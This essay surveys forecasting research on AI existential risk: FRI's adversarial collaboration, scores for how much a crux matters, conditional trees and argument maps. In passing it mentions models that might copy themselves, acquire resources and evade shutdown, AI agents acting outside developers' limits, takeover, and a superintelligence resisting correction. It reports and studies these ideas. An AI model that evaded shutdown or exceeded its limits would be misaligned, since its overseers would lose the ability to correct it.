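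The result gives some support to McCluskey's complaint, because it suggests that people new to the arguments can change their views when somebody presents the case at length. But the Harvard audience started at about 50% and heard mainly from one side, whereas the superforecasters ended the tournament below 1% for extinction, after months in which either side could win prizes for persuasion. A fairer test would randomly assign newcomers to hear the case for concern or the case against it, then give each group the other case a week later. If people moved towards whichever case they had heard last, the organiser would learn little about the arguments from the direction of the change.

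## Bringing two opposed camps together

FRI could test McCluskey's complaint that the tournament had spread its debates too thinly. From 1 April to 31 May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, with 11 people who doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought it might well do so. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute. The camps might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, they might expect different events by 2030, they might expect different events in the longer run, or their worldviews might differ in ways that go beyond AI.

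### Recruiting and running the camps

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and wrote good rationales. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give existential catastrophe a probability above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

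The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Before the debate, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. The two camps then argued on a private online forum, where moderators started discussions and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for participants to forecast in ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour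 on each of four others. Most of the sceptics also attended three sessions with specialists in AI risk.

FRI asked for three to ten hours a week and paid participants by the hour. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows each camp's forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
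|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The rise in the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% means very little, because the median in a group of 11 is the sixth-highest answer. Their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

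Pooling all 22 final forecasts would hide the two camps behind a mean of about 12% or a median of 2.2%.

Most of the concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave reasons that had little to do with the sceptics. FRI attributes three of the six changes to policy, as governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of these three participants went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely. But another, who went from 21% to 18%, said they had thought more deeply about regulation, which their original reasoning had left out, so their change seems to have been at least partly due to the project. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason.

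The sixth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". Under FRI's definition, a world in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people may not count as an existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore lower their forecast of existential catastrophe without becoming less worried about AI.

When FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two camps' medians were still 1% and 32%, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

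### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps gave mostly the same answers. Both listed the sceptics' arguments as that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. They also named similar reasons for concern, including rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, wrote the opposing case in the voice of a concerned participant and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

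The two groups' views of the best arguments for concern differed in some ways. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. The report illustrates this argument with only one participant's remark, so it may not have been central. The sceptics also thought one of the best arguments for concern was that people should prepare for extremely dangerous possibilities even if they are unlikely. The concerned group emphasised this much less, presumably because they thought a catastrophe was fairly likely.

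FRI judged for itself how well the summaries matched and did not directly ask participants whether the other camp had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. An organiser could run a stricter test by mixing a camp's own arguments with its opponents' summaries of them, then asking members of that camp to pick out the ones their opponents wrote.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation moderate, which seems fair. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics almost certainly knew the arguments, but a person can repeat an argument accurately without having weighed it properly.

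### What the camps expected by 2030

The camps did expect different things in the short term. For example, participants forecast whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

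Yet a positive finding would still leave the two camps far apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, with medians of 25% and 1%. The question was among the best for narrowing the dispute, but FRI expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. FRI concluded that differing expectations for 2030 explain little of the disagreement.

That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, a person who gives existential catastrophe a probability of 0.1% can't consistently expect to move much, because a 10% chance of later believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Second, FRI asked about each event separately. A sceptic might be far more alarmed if AI systems evaded shutdown, wrote better AI software without being asked and caused two deadly accidents than if only one of these happened, but nobody forecast the combination. The results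 show that no single question explained much of the gap, but they are weaker evidence about the combined effect of everything the camps expected by 2030.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both camps expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

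FRI used the sceptics' rationales and three follow-up calls to find out why they expected such a long delay. The sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would take longer to master physical skills than cognitive ones. They also thought powerful AI might go unused because it was too expensive or people decided against using it. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

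They also disagreed about AI systems' goals. The sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would give it a reason to kill everyone. One concerned participant, Riley, replied that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't care about sparing the rest, and might kill them too, either to take their resources or as a side effect of building infrastructure.

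The camps came closest to agreeing in a survey that one participant had suggested. FRI asked about a wider set of severe outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The table shows each camp's median probability that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
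| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None before 3023 | 70% | 60% |

FRI reports the totals over a thousand years as 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, which is what remains after subtracting the last row from 100%. But medians don't have to add up to 100%, and the sceptics' figures for the three periods sum to about 40%, which would make the two camps equally pessimistic.

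FRI had changed both the outcomes and the deadline in the question. Including less extreme outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the camps' estimates from about 170 to less than 5, but widens the difference from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the deadline to 3023 as well reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the difference to 10 points.

Similar totals can also hide different fears. For the period before 2100, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. People who have little idea what the next thousand years will bring may also just choose a middling number.

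Some of the sceptics took even small risks from AI seriously, although the group's median was 0.12%. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%.

### How much is worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to more basic differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

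Each camp trusted its own kind of expert, too. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. FRI thinks this is more about information than loyalty, because people assume that someone whose reasoning they trust would change their mind only for a good reason.

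These differences are real, but they may not be worldviews that extend beyond AI. FRI leaves open whether the camps would treat theoretical arguments the same way in other debates. One reader of its summary argued that until someone tests this, the concerned group's reliance on theory could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that this reliance comes from their position in the debate, since sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will occur. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign of a weak argument.

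The number of steps also depends on how a person frames the question. The sceptics counted the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while at least one concerned participant counted the things that must go right for it to survive. A belief in slow change doesn't explain everything either, since the sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Their date of 2450 could come from a general belief in slow change or from specific views about robots and deployment, and the study can't separate the two.

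FRI's recruitment makes this harder to resolve. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group came from the tournament, so the camps differed in training and social circle as well as opinion. An apparent difference in worldview might therefore be a difference in professional habits. To separate the two, an organiser would need worried superforecasters and more sceptical AI researchers. FRI also chose its sceptics from people whose tournament forecasts were below 1%, so anyone the earlier debates had persuaded probably didn't qualify. The collaboration can help explain why these 22 people disagreed, but the size of the gap isn't a measure of how divided experts are in general.

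The sceptics had assigned reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, whereas the concerned group had no similar preparation on the sceptical case and spent less than half as long on the project. The fact that the sceptics did not change their views is therefore fairly good evidence that more exposure to the arguments would not have persuaded them. There is much less evidence about whether the concerned group would have changed theirs after 80 hours with the best sceptical arguments.

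Some of the questions were also hard to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that one criterion for resolving a question was much harder to meet than the others, because for the largest models it would take a team of engineers. Wesley, a participant from the concerned group, had similar trouble and called one of his or her own quick forecasts "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who judged the result. Such ambiguity could hide agreement as easily as disagreement, since a sceptic may imagine an event that only just meets the criteria while a concerned participant imagines an alarming one.

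Small changes of opinion are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held. FRI's participants could agree on what evidence would matter, but most of it would not be available until 2030.

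Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report referred to its "potential and pitfalls". The new wording fits the results better, given how little the camps converged. Journal publication brings outside scrutiny of the analysis, but the small size of the two groups and the way FRI recruited them still limit the findings.

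### A joint text by rival authors

Another group of opponents wrote down what they agreed on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will be gradual. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points on which both sides agreed.

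The project grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Over two days, participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

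Unlike FRI, the group didn't ask for probabilities, but the text in Asterisk contains forecasts. All of them thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can do but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date, but they expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

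Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. Both sides accept that it is "possible" that AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign that statement. FRI's participants had to give numbers, which made such differences harder to hide. But the rivals chose the wording of the joint text themselves, so they were less likely to misread one another's terms.

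The most useful points of agreement are conditional. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon. Their agreement doesn't settle how dangerous such a system would be. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider it essential to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, because they expect other means of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but put more trust in other controls.

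The two sides agreed more easily on policy. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced models, and governments to build technical expertise. They also agree that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI.

Both sides have also described their dispute as one of worldview. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", but then traces it to a forecast that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent such a loop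 from producing superintelligence. People will eventually be able to observe which side is right, so the label "worldview" makes the dispute sound harder to resolve than it is. Kapoor and colleagues were still working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

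## Measuring how much a crux matters

A measurement that could distinguish two futures early helps a debate only if its result would change somebody's mind. FRI tried to quantify this in its 2023 collaboration. Participants forecast the probability of each candidate crux event, and the probability of a catastrophe if that event happened. From these forecasts, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated two scores. *Value of information* is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their own belief. *Value of discrimination* is how much the answer should, on average, narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

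### Value of information

Call a person's probability of catastrophe *u* and their probability for the crux event *c*. Their forecast becomes *u₁* if the event happens and *u₀* if it doesn't. FRI asked for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth, because the forecasts are consistent only if:

u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

A simple score would be the average number of percentage points by which the forecast moves. But FRI thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so it used logarithms. Its score relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one forecast is from another:

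KL(x, y) = x × log(x/y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Suppose a contest scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If *x* is the right probability, KL(x, y) is how much someone should expect to gain by switching from *y* to *x*. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = c × KL(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × KL(u₀, u)

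In one of FRI's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the crux event at 20%. They would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Using base-2 logarithms, the first change scores 0.178 bits and the second 0.008. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.042 bits. About 85% of that comes from the less likely outcome, in which the event happens.

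FRI compares this value with that of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For the concerned participant, who is at 25%, the oracle is worth 0.811 bits, so the crux is worth 5.2% of it. FRI's other example is a sceptic at 1% who also gives the crux a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. That crux is worth 9.5% of the oracle, but less than a fifth as many bits as the concerned participant's, because a person who is nearly certain has little left to learn. The examples represent the median participant in each camp, scored on whichever question was most informative for that person.

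Each percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty that the crux removes on average, about 5% in the first example. This is because the oracle's value is the entropy of the forecast, the usual measure of uncertainty, and the value of information is the expected reduction in entropy. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) note in *CruxBench*, a test of whether AI models can propose good cruxes, that this expected reduction is the same as mutual information, the amount that one event reveals about another.

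The reduction is only an average, though. An appendix to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) equates the KL divergence with the fall in entropy after a positive answer, but the two match only when averaged over both answers. An informative answer can leave someone less certain. In the first example, if the event doesn't happen, the person's entropy rises from 0.811 to 0.878 bits, because 29.7% is closer to even odds than 25% is.

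### Value of discrimination

For two people with forecasts *a* and *b*, FRI measures disagreement by adding what each would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

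VOD = D(a, b) − [m × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × D(a₀, b₀)]

A positive score means the two people should end up closer to agreement. They may give the crux different probabilities, so the weight *m* has to be a compromise. FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. It multiplies their odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability.

In an invented example from the report, Alice puts the risk of doom from AI at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Both would say 60% if AGI arrived, but Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and Bob gives it 1%. The calculation uses a compromise probability of 50%. If AGI arrives, they agree completely, and if it doesn't, they disagree slightly more than before. Learning whether AGI arrives should therefore remove about 40% of their disagreement.

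That result depends on their disagreeing about AGI. Suppose instead that two people give a crux the same probability, *c*. Since each person's current forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, the current gap is the average of the two future gaps:

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

The expected absolute gap can stay the same or grow, but it cannot shrink, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Suppose two people at 30% and 2% both give an event a 20% chance. If it happens, they move to 50% and 6%, and if not, to 25% and 1%. The gap becomes 44 or 24 points, and the average weighted by those chances is 28, the same as at the start. The expected gap would grow if one of the outcomes could make the more worried person the less worried one.

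FRI's logarithmic measure has the same property, because the KL divergence is convex. In this example it rises by about 7%. An organiser who wants a question that will bring two people together therefore has to find one to which they expect different answers, not just one whose answers they would interpret the same way.

### The crux that closed 5% of the gap

The question that narrowed the dispute most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous abilities in leading AI models by the end of 2030. FRI illustrates its effect with a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the pair with the median percentage score among the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

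| | Chance of the finding | Risk of catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22.17% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. But averaging the two future gaps using the 22.17% chance gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of roughly 4.5%. The difference is small, and it seems to arise because FRI applied the 5.35%, which is correct for the logarithmic measure, to the gap in points.

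The choice of weight matters more. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. Yael can't coherently expect their own forecast to fall on average, and Blake's barely moves whatever the answer is. The gap is therefore expected to narrow only if Blake's opinion that the finding is unlikely gets some weight. If the evaluator reports these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now.

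This also explains much of the wider ranking. Sceptics usually gave dramatic events a lower probability than the concerned participants did, whether the events were alarming or reassuring. The concerned participants become less worried when an alarming event fails to happen, which narrows the gap between the camps, and more worried when a reassuring event fails to happen, which widens it. Most of the questions that narrowed the gap were about alarming events, such as AI writing better AI or a war between major powers, while most of those that widened it were about reassuring ones, such as a six-month international pause or a solution to alignment.

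In 2025 and 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits that their developers set for them, which comes close to parts of the evaluator question's wording. But the question resolves only if an evaluator concludes that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, either in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. No evaluator appears to have concluded this, and none of the 22 participants appears to have reported changing their forecasts in response to the incidents. FRI could learn a good deal by asking them again before 2030, because most of their predictions about how their own views would change are still untested.

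### Which questions scored highest

The table shows median scores for some of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline. The value of information is a percentage of the oracle's value, and the value of discrimination is a percentage of a pair's initial disagreement.

| Event | Probability: concerned | Probability: sceptics | VOI: concerned | VOI: sceptics | VOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | +5.35% |
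| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | +0.57% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | +2.11% |
| Accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
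| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | +0.09% |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | −0.03% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The camps' other top questions had little in common. The concerned camp mostly wanted to know about alignment and the abilities of misaligned systems, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and actual cases of AI seeking power. Research that settled one camp's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other camp's views.

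The score for peers is less useful than it looks. If participants took a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information, as FRI believes, the question is a proxy for evidence they couldn't name. An organiser should ask what might have convinced those peers and turn the answers into further questions.

Near-term economic growth was a weak crux for both camps. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that 4% growth would not be extraordinary by the standards of the late 1990s. But FRI's question about whether world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070 was worth 8.93% of the oracle to the median concerned participant, more than any question with a 2030 deadline. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight that it would lower it and four that it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that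 people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

The order of the lower-ranked questions is mostly noise. When FRI repeatedly resampled its 11 sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others about 75% of the time, but many of the rest changed rank. The evaluator question has better support as a way to narrow the dispute, because it was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting two versions of it together.

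### Conditional trees

The collaboration's participants proposed most of their own cruxes. FRI also developed a way to draw cruxes out of experts in an interview of about an hour, using conditional trees. A conditional tree starts with a forecast of a final outcome, then branches at events that would change that forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI or existential risk, and three superforecasters. The final outcome in their trees was human extinction from AI by 2100, again defined as a population below 5,000.

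An interviewer first asked for the person's probability of that outcome without asking for reasons. The interviewee then thought of events that could happen by an early date, had at least a 10% chance, and would substantially raise the forecast. After choosing the best one, the interviewee made it more concrete and gave a new forecast that assumed it had happened. The interviewer drew this on a diagram and repeated the process for two later dates. (People who started with very high forecasts could look for reassuring events instead.)

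FRI turned the results into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated. It then compared 13 of them with ten AI questions chosen mainly for their popularity on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

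The highest-scoring question was about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response being ineffectual. It averaged 6.34% of the oracle's value. The next, at 3.55%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights or access on a large scale by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best popular question scored only 0.28%. It asked whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

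The method clearly produced questions that these eight people found more informative, but the comparison favoured it, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions for many reasons and few of those questions are meant to predict human extinction. With so few raters, one person who expects a large change of opinion can also raise the average considerably. The collaboration reported medians instead of averages, so its sceptics' 1.15% for their best question doesn't show that the interviews found better questions.

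Thirteen of the 21 interviewed experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, but relatively sceptical superforecasters rated the questions. This may have made the method less effective, since the two groups again seemed to care about different things. Superforecasters found concrete harms more informative, while experts gave more weight to AI's capabilities and to whether alignment had succeeded. In August 2024, *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, let anyone forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators.

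McCaslin and colleagues report that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and that the format may have encouraged this. The interviewers didn't ask how probable each event was and later thought they should have. The process also took a lot of staff time, so FRI recommends that future interviews be shorter and aim for only one or two finished questions each.

### Errors in the scores

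Both scores depend on conditional forecasts, which people find difficult. FRI dropped 13 of the collaboration's observations, or 2%, because they were logically incoherent. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and says they would move to 1% if it happened. That case alone adds 0.2% (20% × 1%) to the overall risk, so their forecast if the event did *not* happen would have to be −0.125%. FRI calculated that last forecast instead of asking for it, so less extreme mistakes could pass unnoticed. Organisers can ask for both conditional forecasts, show participants what the two together imply, and let them correct whichever number looks wrong.

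Tiny probabilities make the scores fragile even when the forecasts are consistent. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% would move to 1% after an alarming discovery. If they give the discovery a 1% chance, the question is worth about 1.8% of the oracle, and if they give it a 2% chance, about 3.8%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% one, yet the difference roughly doubles the score. It is even harder to say what evidence could support a figure like 0.0000001%, the lowest forecast among the sceptics.

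More time can also change the answers. FRI asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI, first in a ten-minute forecast and later in one that took about an hour. In the quick version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe to 37% if the disasters happened. In the longer version the figure was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some of that range may reflect real disagreement about whether disasters would frighten governments into acting, but a median that rises in one version and falls in the other is weak support for a ranking.

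A conditional forecast also doesn't show what an event would cause. Someone who believes that strict AI laws reduce the risk might still become more worried after hearing that a government had passed them, because they would infer that AI had already done something alarming. Policymakers who want to know whether a law would help need to ask about its effect separately.

People may not change their minds in the way they predict. The concerned participants mostly expected policy measures to make little difference to their forecasts, yet policy news lowered some of those forecasts during the project. CruxBench avoids this problem by measuring actual changes in market prices. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose cruxes for 293 prediction-market questions, then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before a crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after. More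 capable models proposed more informative cruxes, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline based on random timing.

Prices can move for other reasons on the same day, and traders may have anticipated the answer. The results also concern events that markets could resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about cruxes for a catastrophe by 2100. Still, the approach would suit a standing panel such as LEAP. An organiser could record what members say they would believe given each possible answer, ask for their forecasts again once the answer is known, and compare the two.

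These checks won't find a crux that nobody thought to list. Even the collaboration's best question left about 95% of the typical disagreement unresolved. The rest could come from events after 2030, questions that nobody proposed, or beliefs that no forecast question captures. Participants could look for missing questions by using each other's reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities, on the grounds that correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one.

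A combination of events may also be an important crux, but the collaboration didn't score combinations. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about sets of answers to four questions, including how likely each set was and how high the risk of extinction would be if it occurred. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers and ten have 1,024, so an organiser can test combinations only after cutting the list to a few questions.

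## Drawing an argument map from written reasons

An organiser can score a crux only after somebody has proposed it. Delphi comments, essays and interviews contain many more possible cruxes, mixed with examples, asides and points that several people make in different words. An argument map breaks this material into separate claims, shows which claims support which, and records who accepts each one. It can be a diagram or a table.

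### From comments to claims

The organiser first extracts the claims from the written reasons. Each entry should hold one claim that a person could accept or reject, with the original sentence beside it so that anyone can check the wording. "Licensing would be slow and wouldn't work abroad" needs two entries, because a member may accept only one of the two claims.

The organiser then merges duplicates. If thirty members make the same point, the organiser writes one version and keeps a list of the comments it replaces. If it is unclear whether two entries make the same point, it is safer to leave them separate, because combining them later is easier than finding out which members meant something different.

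The organiser then links premises to conclusions. Some premises support a conclusion only in combination, so a person who rejects one has no reason left to accept the conclusion. Others each support it independently. The map has to distinguish the two kinds. It should also include any premise that an argument needs but nobody stated, marked as the organiser's addition.

Members now say whether they accept each claim and, separately, each link, because somebody can accept every premise and still deny that the conclusion follows. Silence doesn't count as agreement, since a member who never mentioned a claim may reject it or never have thought about it. Finally, the organiser returns the map to the people whose reasoning it describes and corrects whatever they say is wrong. In a Delphi, the next round is a convenient time to do this.

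### A dispute over licensing

Suppose two panelists comment on a law that would require a licence to train the most advanced AI models. Mira writes that within five years somebody will probably train a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that a licensing law would stop this. Tomas also expects such a model within five years, but most of his comment is about small companies, which he says couldn't afford the lawyers. He adds at the end that dangerous training would move abroad.

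The organiser's first draft gives Tomas two separate reasons for opposing the law. When he gets it back, the organiser asks whether he would still be opposed if the law did stop most dangerous training. He says no, because the harm to small companies would then be worth accepting. Mira hadn't mentioned small companies, but she agrees about the harm and also thinks it worth accepting. The corrected map looks like this:

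| Claim | Type | Mira | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Without a licensing law, somebody will probably train such a model within five years | Forecast | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2. A licensing law would prevent most such training instead of moving it abroad | Causal | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3. The law would make it harder for small companies to compete | Causal | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4. Preventing most such training is worth that cost | Value | Accepts | Accepts |
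| 5. The government should require a licence (from 1 to 4 together) | Conclusion | Accepts | Rejects |

Claim 2 is the crux. A survey that asked only for their forecasts would have found no disagreement, and a count of the words in Tomas's comment would have suggested that competition was the crux. The organiser can now divide claim 2 into smaller questions, such as how many data centres outside the law's reach could train such a model, and whether other governments would pass similar laws.

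A third member, Ines, accepts the first four claims but rejects the fifth. She thinks making developers pay for any damage would prevent just as much dangerous training at a lower cost. The organiser therefore adds the missing premise, that no cheaper measure would work as well, and asks Mira and Tomas about it too.

### Two maps of the alignment debate

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) drew the best-known early map of the AI debate by reading the arguments, without a panel. Their diagram, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, connects disputed hypotheses to one another, to possible catastrophes and to approaches to safety research. Their notes list 15 hypotheses, each phrased as a question. One is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit. Cottier and Shah thought this was a strong crux for whether people fear a superintelligence that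 resists correction and want something close to proof that it is safe.

The diagram also connects disputes that can look separate. Some researchers hope to make AI systems correctable by running experiments and fixing mistakes as they go. That plan requires plenty of time for trial and error, so anyone who expects a sudden jump in AI's abilities has a reason to doubt it.

The diagram has no probabilities, and its arrows stand for loose evidential relations rather than strict implications. It also leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, although outsiders might dispute some of them. One reader pointed out that it covered accidents but not misuse, and omitted the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. When another reader asked about a particular arrow, one author replied that, a few months on, he couldn't be certain why it was there,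 and that the arrow the reader had expected wasn't important enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". An organiser can avoid forgetting why an arrow is there by writing down the reason when drawing it.

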